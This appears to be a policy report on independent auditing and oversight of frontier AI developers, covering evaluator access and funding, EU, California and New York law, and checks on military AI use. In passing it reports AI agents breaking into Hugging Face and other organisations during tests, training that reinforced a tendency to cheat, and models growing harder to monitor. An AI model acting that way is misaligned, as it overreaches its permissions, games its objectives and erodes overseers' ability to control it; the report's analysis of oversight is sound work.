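New York City has already tried to require a much simpler kind of AI audit. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

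The auditor's main task is to calculate the share of people the tool selects in each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divide it by the share for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply. The auditor must have no financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker and no part in building or using the tool, but the employer picks and pays the auditor.

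In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, meaning that fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers make that decision themselves and need not tell anyone, so the investigators could not distinguish a lawful absence from a violation. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people with experience of the system and concluded that it had not become an effective auditing regime, partly because the participants disagreed about who counted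 as a legitimate auditor.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a similarly discouraging review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to raise a concern about hiring software, three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances.

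This last comparison is effectively a back-check, though it revealed failures by the regulator rather than by an auditor. Bias in hiring is unusually easy to audit, because the calculation is simple and the law specifies it. A law that let AI developers decide whether their own models were dangerous enough to need an audit would probably have the same problem, and the measurements would be much harder.

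### Access that the company can withdraw

Nearly every outside evaluator of a frontier developer depends on that developer's permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) proposes that developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is sensible advice for designing an experiment, but it lets the company being inspected decide when and how deeply it is inspected.

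METR has the longest public record of this work. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In the first, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on, but could not publish the answers, so readers had to trust METR that the answers were good enough.

The terms have since improved. When METR got employee-level access in October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. These terms are better for the public than those Transluce accepted at OpenAI, which keep findings about internal-only models out of Transluce's public report.

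A company that cannot block a report can still influence its contents by limiting the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the terms that METR and OpenAI agreed in July for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The terms excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training and how OpenAI could correct it, both of which directly affect whether something similar will happen again. OpenAI conducted its own investigation of the training and reported that the process had reinforced a tendency to cheat in complex ways. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this unflattering finding, but outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of the most important part of the investigation.

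In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published a week after Anthropic's announcement, Aswad (2026) questions whether the company's approach will create meaningful oversight. An older METR post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, states that the group had not intended to claim "to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight. METR's access is far deeper now, but oversight also requires someone to act on a bad finding, and METR cannot delay a release or fine anyone. Apollo Research, which has its own team inside OpenAI, similarly warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

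### Who pays the evaluators?

Some evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing the companies' money. METR is funded by donations, accepts none from employees of frontier developers, and has never taken funding from an AI company, though it does accept large amounts of free model use. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so philanthropy can evidently support at least one serious evaluator. Miles Brundage's non-profit AVERI also refuses cash from AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models, according to MINT Research.

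In the model, these policies reduce *V*, but not to zero. METR has no fee to lose, but it would lose its access, and with nothing to evaluate it may find it harder to raise money. The free model use also has value, although METR discloses it and could presumably buy some if a company stopped providing it.

Anthropic, by contrast, will directly fund an evaluation by Accenture, a large consulting firm. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic, attack its newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

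Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. Accenture could survive the loss of Anthropic's fees, just as Andersen could have survived the loss of Enron's. But the loss may matter more to the people running the project inside Accenture, and because the firm has built its own programming work around Claude, it has a reason not to announce that Claude is unsafe. However, Accenture also has thousands of other clients who rely on its reputation, and as a big customer of Anthropic, it has an interest in learning about faults early.

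Anthropic admits that evaluation should not work this way, and says the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from government, though neither source exists yet for this purpose. Brundage has also suggested pooled funding, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". The model favours the second idea, because a fee does little harm if the company can't switch auditors after a bad report. Microsoft's review of its work for the Israeli defence ministry would have been more convincing if someone else had picked the law firm.

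An auditor can also lack independence because it has ties to the company's competitors. Anthropic is in early talks about evaluation with Hugging Face, which hosts many models that compete with Claude. Such an evaluator might be too harsh, or at least give Anthropic an excuse to dismiss its findings.

A few technical methods reduce the need to trust either side. In August 2026, AVERI tested a commercial Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside a protected part of Google's cloud that hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. MINT Research notes that AVERI still relied on Google's own services to confirm that the system was secure, and could not inspect all of the code. Google received a confidential report. The public received a description of the method without a safety score, so outsiders could not use it to judge whether the model was safe.

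### People who change sides

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small pool. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI, as had Brundage. Mikita Balesni moved from Apollo Research to OpenAI. These moves have clear benefits, since someone who has trained frontier models knows where a problem is likely to be. But an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer, which can pay far more than a non-profit, has a reason to stay on good terms with it. In the model, that hope adds to *V* even if the evaluator's employer accepts no money from the developer.

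A waiting period like the one in American financial auditing would help, but if evaluators had to wait a year before joining any developer, some of the best candidates would go straight to the developers instead. A narrower rule that applied only to the company they had just assessed would keep most of the benefit.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator inside a company also depends on that company's employees, who know which documents exist and what they mean. In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of it.

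OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company as saying that an investigation found the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the break-in.

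The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they also denied leaking concerns, reported in the press in September, about how hard OpenAI's Astra model is to monitor.

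The main evidence for a link to METR is Korbak's report of a conversation, and it covers only his own case. His account is specific, and OpenAI's public statements do not address what he says he was told. But neither rules out that he shared something with METR that he should not have, and an employer may have legal reasons to say little about why it dismissed someone. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages and the policy.

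The three feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which it included in the pilots it announced in November. Whether it has restricted outside auditors is harder to judge, because Apollo complained in December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot.

Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, employees who saw a colleague lose his job after months of dealing with an outside evaluator may now tell evaluators less, and an evaluator could not know what they left out. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing written rules on what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone for answers that follow them. It could also let METR report any interference directly to the board committee that receives Transluce's full findings.

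## Which laws require outside checks, and do they cover military use?

As of December 2026, none of the European Union, California and New York requires every frontier developer to undergo an independent audit. The EU comes closest, because most leading developers have signed its code of practice, which calls for outside evaluators, and the EU's regulator can demand access to a model and test it. California and New York mainly require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these laws lets an outsider check how an armed force uses a model.

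### A duty to publish and a duty to be checked

The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. It places some duties on all providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and heavier duties on providers of the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the heavier duties address large-scale harms, such as those from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

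A company can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but it must still obey the act and show its compliance in another way.

California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and later amendments made it similar to California's law.

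| | EU AI Act and its Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for the most advanced, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies as in California |
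| Duty to publish | A summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of the safety framework and model reports where needed to deal with risks | The safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | Much the same as in California |
| Duty to tell the government | Full model reports, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, under the Code | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
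| Duty to be checked | Outside evaluation under the Code, with two exceptions; the Commission may also test a model itself | None; the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | None; a new state office will oversee developers |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
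| Status in December 2026 | Duties apply since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's maximum penalties are much larger than California's for big developers. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million.

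### What Europe's regulator can examine

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, but a company's own staff can do that. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code, requires qualified external evaluators to test a model for each major risk before it goes on sale. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

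A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is no more capable or dangerous than one that has already been through the whole process. This exception is sensible and will rarely apply to a developer's best new model. The second is when the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call, and found none. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception may matter more, because only a handful of groups can do these evaluations.

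The developer also picks the evaluator, though it must explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, and that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The Code lists possibilities, such as a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, but a developer can argue that any of them is inappropriate in a given case.

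Under the Code, the AI Office gets the full report on each model, including any reports from evaluators, while the public gets at most a summary.

The European Commission's power to run its own evaluation goes much further. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand source code, model weights, access to the machines that host the model, and "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing. Transluce and Apollo have much less access at OpenAI.

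The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must then consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with *any* developer in at least the previous 12 months, but it does not have to exclude experts with these ties. A strict ban could exclude METR, Apollo and Transluce, which have all had agreements with OpenAI in 2026, and would leave few people able to do the job. A developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one.

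In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. Outside evaluators who work by invitation have no comparable power.

#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after their models broke into other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but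 the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

The Commission later asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, how they had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories argue that the act's most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

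Under the EU AI Act, a request for information produces another statement from the company, although giving the regulator false information can bring a fine. An evaluation would produce independent evidence, but it needs staff. The evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for enforcing the Act as a whole.

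#### Does the act cover testing?

The act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. The incidents that prompted the requests happened during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this research exemption puts testing outside the act.

The Commission has at least two possible answers. One is that companies that signed the Code agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. This is legally weak, because a voluntary code cannot extend the act. A better answer is that the exemption ends when a model goes on sale, so a company that tests an existing product carelessly could still be in breach. If the lawyers win, Europe's regulator will have little power over the stage at which the models broke out, though it will have strong powers over finished models.

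### What California and New York add

SB 53 turns some voluntary commitments into binding ones. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or about its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Unannounced revisions like those described earlier could now be illegal in California.

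The company still writes the framework and can weaken it openly. Legislators removed a requirement for yearly independent audits from an earlier version of the bill. Without those audits, the state attorney general, who enforces the act, would normally need a whistleblower, a leak or a lawsuit to learn that a published statement was false. The office's November suit against OpenAI shows that it is willing to go to court.

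The definitions also leave gaps. California counts the theft of model weights, or a loss of control over a model, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls may count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows that such a risk has grown. The break-in at Hugging Face may not have met any of these tests. Europe's Code requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

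SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer's report under the act therefore need not discuss what the Pentagon might lawfully do with the model, even if it could affect many people. The act also usually wouldn't cover a false claim about limits on the model's use, such as a statement that no customer uses it for mass surveillance, because the claim doesn't concern catastrophic risk. General laws against deceiving consumers or investors might cover it, but someone would first have to find out that it was false.

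### Protection for staff who speak up

Employees are often the only people who know that a published claim is untrue. SB 53 protects those who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's act has no whistleblower rules, so staff there would depend on the state's general labour law.

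In Europe, people who work with AI providers can report possible violations through a secure tool run by the AI Office. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has also covered breaches of the AI Act. The Code's examples of a healthy culture include not punishing staff who report risks to the authorities, which is weaker than a ban on retaliation.

These protections cover reports to governments and superiors, but they do not clearly cover what an employee tells an outside evaluator. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but OpenAI disputes this. If he is right, SB 53 would probably not have protected those conversations, because evaluators are not on its list of the people to whom employees can report. A legislature could close this gap by adding any evaluator appointed by the developer or by law.

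### The proposals of 2026

The US government tests some models before release through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but companies take part voluntarily. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that President Trump opposes new AI regulation and has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX". In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was developing secret safety measures with companies and that lawmakers had attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

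Companies and legislators have proposed several ways to make outside checks more regular:

- *An industry standards body.* Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers.
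- *The FRONTIER bill.* This bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. OpenAI backs it.
- *Amodei's plan.* In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but opposes a general pause.

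*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the first two, along with Elon Musk's suggestion that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models.

The proposals differ most in what happens after a bad result. American stockbrokers must generally belong to their regulator, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises that regulator. An AI body not backed by law would have no such power over a company that left. It would be more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which never expelled anyone. Amodei's plan is the strongest on this point because it would let a government stop a training run. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she wants include agreed measurement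 standards and a duty to fix whatever the testers find.

#### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). There are good reasons to worry about this. A company as large as Anthropic can easily afford testing and resident evaluators, while a newcomer might not be able to. The leading companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology well enough to write the rules. Several want to reassure investors before selling shares to the public, which gives them a reason to look responsible. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

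The best reply is that rejecting these laws would leave the companies with even more control, because they would keep writing their own safety frameworks and choosing who may test their models. Legislators can also spare newcomers. California exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of SB 53, and Europe's safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Parts of Amodei's plan would restrict the leading companies most, since only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to build the next one.

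That reply answers the complaint about newcomers better than the complaint about influence. Three developers could well capture a standards body that they set up and paid for. The complaint about influence is much less convincing against a regulator that picks its own experts and makes them declare their interests, as the Commission does.

### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

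The alerts could be useful. A working system should have told the Australian government about the June breach of its Medicare portal well before September. But the Call sets no deadlines, so a company could wait three months and still say it had shared the alert. It also has no common risk limits, and its phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when to be tested. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

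### Europe's exclusion of military systems

Most of these laws and proposals concern the safety of models, not how customers use them. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of future catastrophes distracts from military systems that "are already used to kill people".

The AI Act explicitly excludes military use. Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts any AI system sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a public body or a private company. Because of the word "exclusively", if a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, the act still covers the civilian product, but not the army's use of it.

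The exclusion also refers to AI *systems*, while the duties described above apply to general-purpose *models*. A developer that sells a model in Europe must therefore assess the model's risks even if it also supplies armed forces. Military customers benefit somewhat from this, though indirectly, because they may be using a version of a model that someone outside the company has tested. But the safeguards may differ in the military version, as they do for Claude, and the Code lets companies redact their reports to the AI Office where national security laws require it.

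*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act gives two reasons for the exclusion. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, and the recital describes public international law as the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The first reason is strong because member states never gave the EU power over their armies.

The boundary is less clear for surveillance. The act covers police work and public security but not national security. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional law, argues that public and national security are hard to tell apart in practice, and that a future court ruling could narrow the exclusion. An interior ministry that used one system to look for both terrorists and burglars would have a reason to describe the work as national security.

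### The legal review of new weapons

The international law that the EU defers to also relies on armed forces to check themselves. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a country that develops or buys a new weapon, or adopts a new method of warfare, to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers might check, for example, whether a weapon can be aimed at a specific military target.

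Countries conduct these reviews themselves, usually in secret, and do not have to share the results with anyone. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. The Pentagon's own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. The Army and the Air Force carry out many of them, and Hegseth dismissed both services' top lawyers in February 2025.

This procedure suits AI badly because a supplier may replace a model every few months, while a missile behaves much the same way ten years after its review. It is also unclear whether targeting software like Maven counts as a weapon or a method of warfare at all. A cautious country could review such software anyway and repeat the review after each major update.

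### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer might do that by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive does not ban weapons from killing without a person's approval, though many people believe it does.

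The directive also requires realistic testing, a legal review, and approval by senior officials for the most autonomous weapons. Three of them, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and a similar group must approve it again before it goes into service. How much of this applies depends on what the system does:

- A drone that chooses vehicles and attacks them without further orders needs both approvals.
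- A gun that shoots down incoming missiles at a base while an operator supervises does not need them, because the directive exempts this kind of defence.
- A homing missile that an officer fires at a chosen target counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from the approvals too.
- A language model that ranks targets for an officer to approve is not itself a weapon that selects and attacks targets, so its use needs no senior approval.
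- Cyber weapons are outside the directive altogether.

The directive would therefore not have required special approval for the way Maven reportedly used Claude in Iran. It also weakens OpenAI's contract clause on autonomous weapons, because that clause depends on what law and Pentagon policy require. The policy the contract cites lets a weapon attack without a person approving each target, once the officials have signed off.

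The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior approvals, but not the legal review, for urgent military need. The Pentagon's leaders can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The defence policy act for 2024 requires them to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports to the same committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements are a real check because a small number of legislators learn what the Pentagon has decided, but nobody outside the Pentagon has to agree beforehand.

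### Who can look inside the Pentagon?

Several official bodies can see much more than any AI company or private auditor. Some belong to the Pentagon, so they meet this report's definition of external verification only to the extent that they can act without permission from Pentagon leaders.

| Body | What it can see | Main limit | What has changed since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Nearly all of the department's records, and documents from contractors by subpoena | The secretary can stop work on sensitive operations or intelligence, but must then tell Congress | Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025 |
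| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress | Contracts, spending and programme records, including classified ones | It has difficulty getting access to intelligence work, and its recommendations are not binding | House appropriators proposed cutting its budget by about half in 2025, but Congress kept funding roughly level |
| Congressional committees | Classified briefings, testimony and documents, by subpoena if necessary | The majority party decides what to pursue, and members cannot freely publish secrets | Control of both chambers passes to the Democrats in January 2027 |
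| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent test office | Test plans and results for major programmes | Software bought as a service may never become a major programme | Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 staff to 46 in May 2025 |

The test office has lost the most capacity. Congress created it in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the Pentagon and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. He is partly right about duplication, since each service has its own testers, but they work for the organisation that wants the weapon, and the office was meant to correct that conflict of interest. The cuts came just as the Pentagon was preparing to adopt AI much faster.

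Oversight of surveillance has also weakened. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, reviews counterterrorism programmes and can see classified material. In January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, leaving too few to open new inquiries.

Congress may become more active. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Their committee chairs will be able to demand the unredacted contracts with OpenAI and Google, the records of the Minab strike, and the logs of the monitor in the national security version of Claude. No private auditor could compel the Pentagon to produce these. The value of this oversight would still depend largely on whether the committees hire people who can interpret the records, and on how much they can publish.

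### Bills in Congress and talks at the UN

A new law would be an unusually effective limit because the Pentagon wants contracts that allow any *lawful* use. If Congress made a use illegal, the contracts with Google, OpenAI and every other supplier that accepted those terms would immediately stop allowing it, and no supplier would have to negotiate the change.

In April 2026, two months after the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* described Congress as far from passing limits on military AI. Advocates hoped to add such limits to the annual defence policy bill. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute wanted more transparency about AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before the armed forces deploy a system. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to verify AI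 systems before the Pentagon awards a contract.

The group also proposed a "five-second rule", which would give a human operator at least five seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision. The rule would prevent the most extreme kind of rubber-stamping, and auditors could easily check compliance from time-stamped records. But it would hardly have affected the opening of the Iran war, when 1,000 targets were reportedly struck in the first 24 hours. Even a single officer approving all of them one at a time would have had an average of 86 seconds for each.

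On surveillance, Congress could pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal records that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. The bill would settle much of the argument about purchased location data that OpenAI's amended contract leaves open, at least for the agencies it names. Even if Democrats win both chambers, a president could veto this bill or any other new limit.

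International talks have moved even more slowly. Parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons in a formal expert group since 2017. The group's latest mandate was to work out the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for further talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. But the expert group works by consensus, so Russia alone can block an agreement there.

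The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. No such treaty is in force. Supporters could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did with the bans on landmines and cluster bombs, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a software update can remove a drone's need for a person's approval without changing how the drone looks to an inspector.

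## Who ought to set the limits and check them?

Setting limits on how an armed force uses AI is a separate job from checking that it keeps to them, and it would be better to give the two jobs to different bodies. Legislatures would set the limits in public, and someone whom neither the supplier nor the customer controls would do the checking. Companies would stay free to refuse work they think wrong. People who argue about military AI often want to give both jobs to the company that built the model, or both to the government that bought it. A few uses may deserve a ban however good the checks are.

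### Is the system safe, and is the use right?

Suppose a government buys a year of its citizens' messages and uses a model to score each person's loyalty. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a similar example and argues that current American law allows this if the government buys the data from a company.

Suppose also that the model scores a city of one million people and mislabels one in a hundred, or 10,000 people. An auditor could measure that error rate, and the developer could then reduce it. But even if the model made no errors, the government would still have a file on the loyalty of a million people.

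The error rate is a matter of safety, which concerns whether a system does what people intend and what happens when it doesn't. Whether a government should score its citizens' loyalty at all is a question about use. An audit compares a company's claims and practices with a standard, so it can answer safety questions such as the error rate. It can also supply facts about use, such as whether an office sent requests that a red line forbids, but it cannot show that the red line is in the right place.

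The two questions are connected, because a good purpose does not excuse a tool that often picks the wrong target, but Anthropic's two red lines show how much they can differ. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow fully autonomous weapons, saying AI is "simply not reliable enough" to power them. This objection should weaken as models improve, and a thorough audit might one day resolve it. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because a better model makes it cheaper to watch everyone.

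### Trust, and grounds for reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because he had never agreed to tell them the time. Trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, so a failure can feel like a betrayal.

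We can have good grounds for relying on people without knowing anything about their goodwill. In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Schneier (2023) lists the strangers he had trusted by 10:30 one morning, including the pilot of his plane and the engineers who maintained it. He presumably knew nothing of their characters, but pilots need licences, inspectors examine aircraft, and investigators publish the causes of crashes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI and trust* reports Schneier's conclusion that people have to design and govern trust in AI instead of treating it as a human trait projected onto machines.

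Google's staff were asking for grounds of this kind in 2026, while the company was negotiating classified work with the Pentagon. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that Sofia Liguori, then an engineer at Google DeepMind, said the main response to their concerns was encouragement to trust the leadership to sign good contracts. Google's leaders may well have deserved that trust, but their goodwill is not evidence of what the Pentagon does on a network that Google cannot see.

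Accountability requires more than evidence. The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defines it as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences. A company that publishes a summary of its own investigation explains its conduct, but it chooses which questions to answer and what consequences follow.

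Pope Leo XIV asked for something close to Bovens's definition in an address on 30 October 2026. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he called for "independent oversight" and for institutions that let people examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for any harm. He also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because people who suffer harm would have to "confront a faceless entity". His point also applies to ordinary contracts, because a victim's family has nobody to question if the developer blames the customer, the customer blames the software and the officer blames the target list.

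### Should companies judge for themselves?

AI companies know their systems better than any legislator. They can also change a rule in days, while a law may take years. And they are as free as anyone else to refuse to take part in something they think is wrong. Anthropic relied on all three claims when it rejected the Pentagon's terms, most clearly on surveillance, where it thought the law had fallen behind.

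A developer knows its model but may know very little about how a customer uses it, so the claim about knowledge is only partly true. Even the developer's own staff may not tell it what they know about that use. IHRB writes that Microsoft's first review of its work for the Israeli military cleared the company "partly because those who knew most told the least".

A company can also sign a contract that restricts its power to limit how its services are used. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Nimbus, the $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021, barred the companies from shutting down the services or denying them to particular government bodies.

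Companies also disagree about what is wrong. IHRB reports that Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, has described its mission as "to scare enemies, and on occasion, kill them". Letting suppliers set the limits means accepting Karp's judgement as well as Amodei's.

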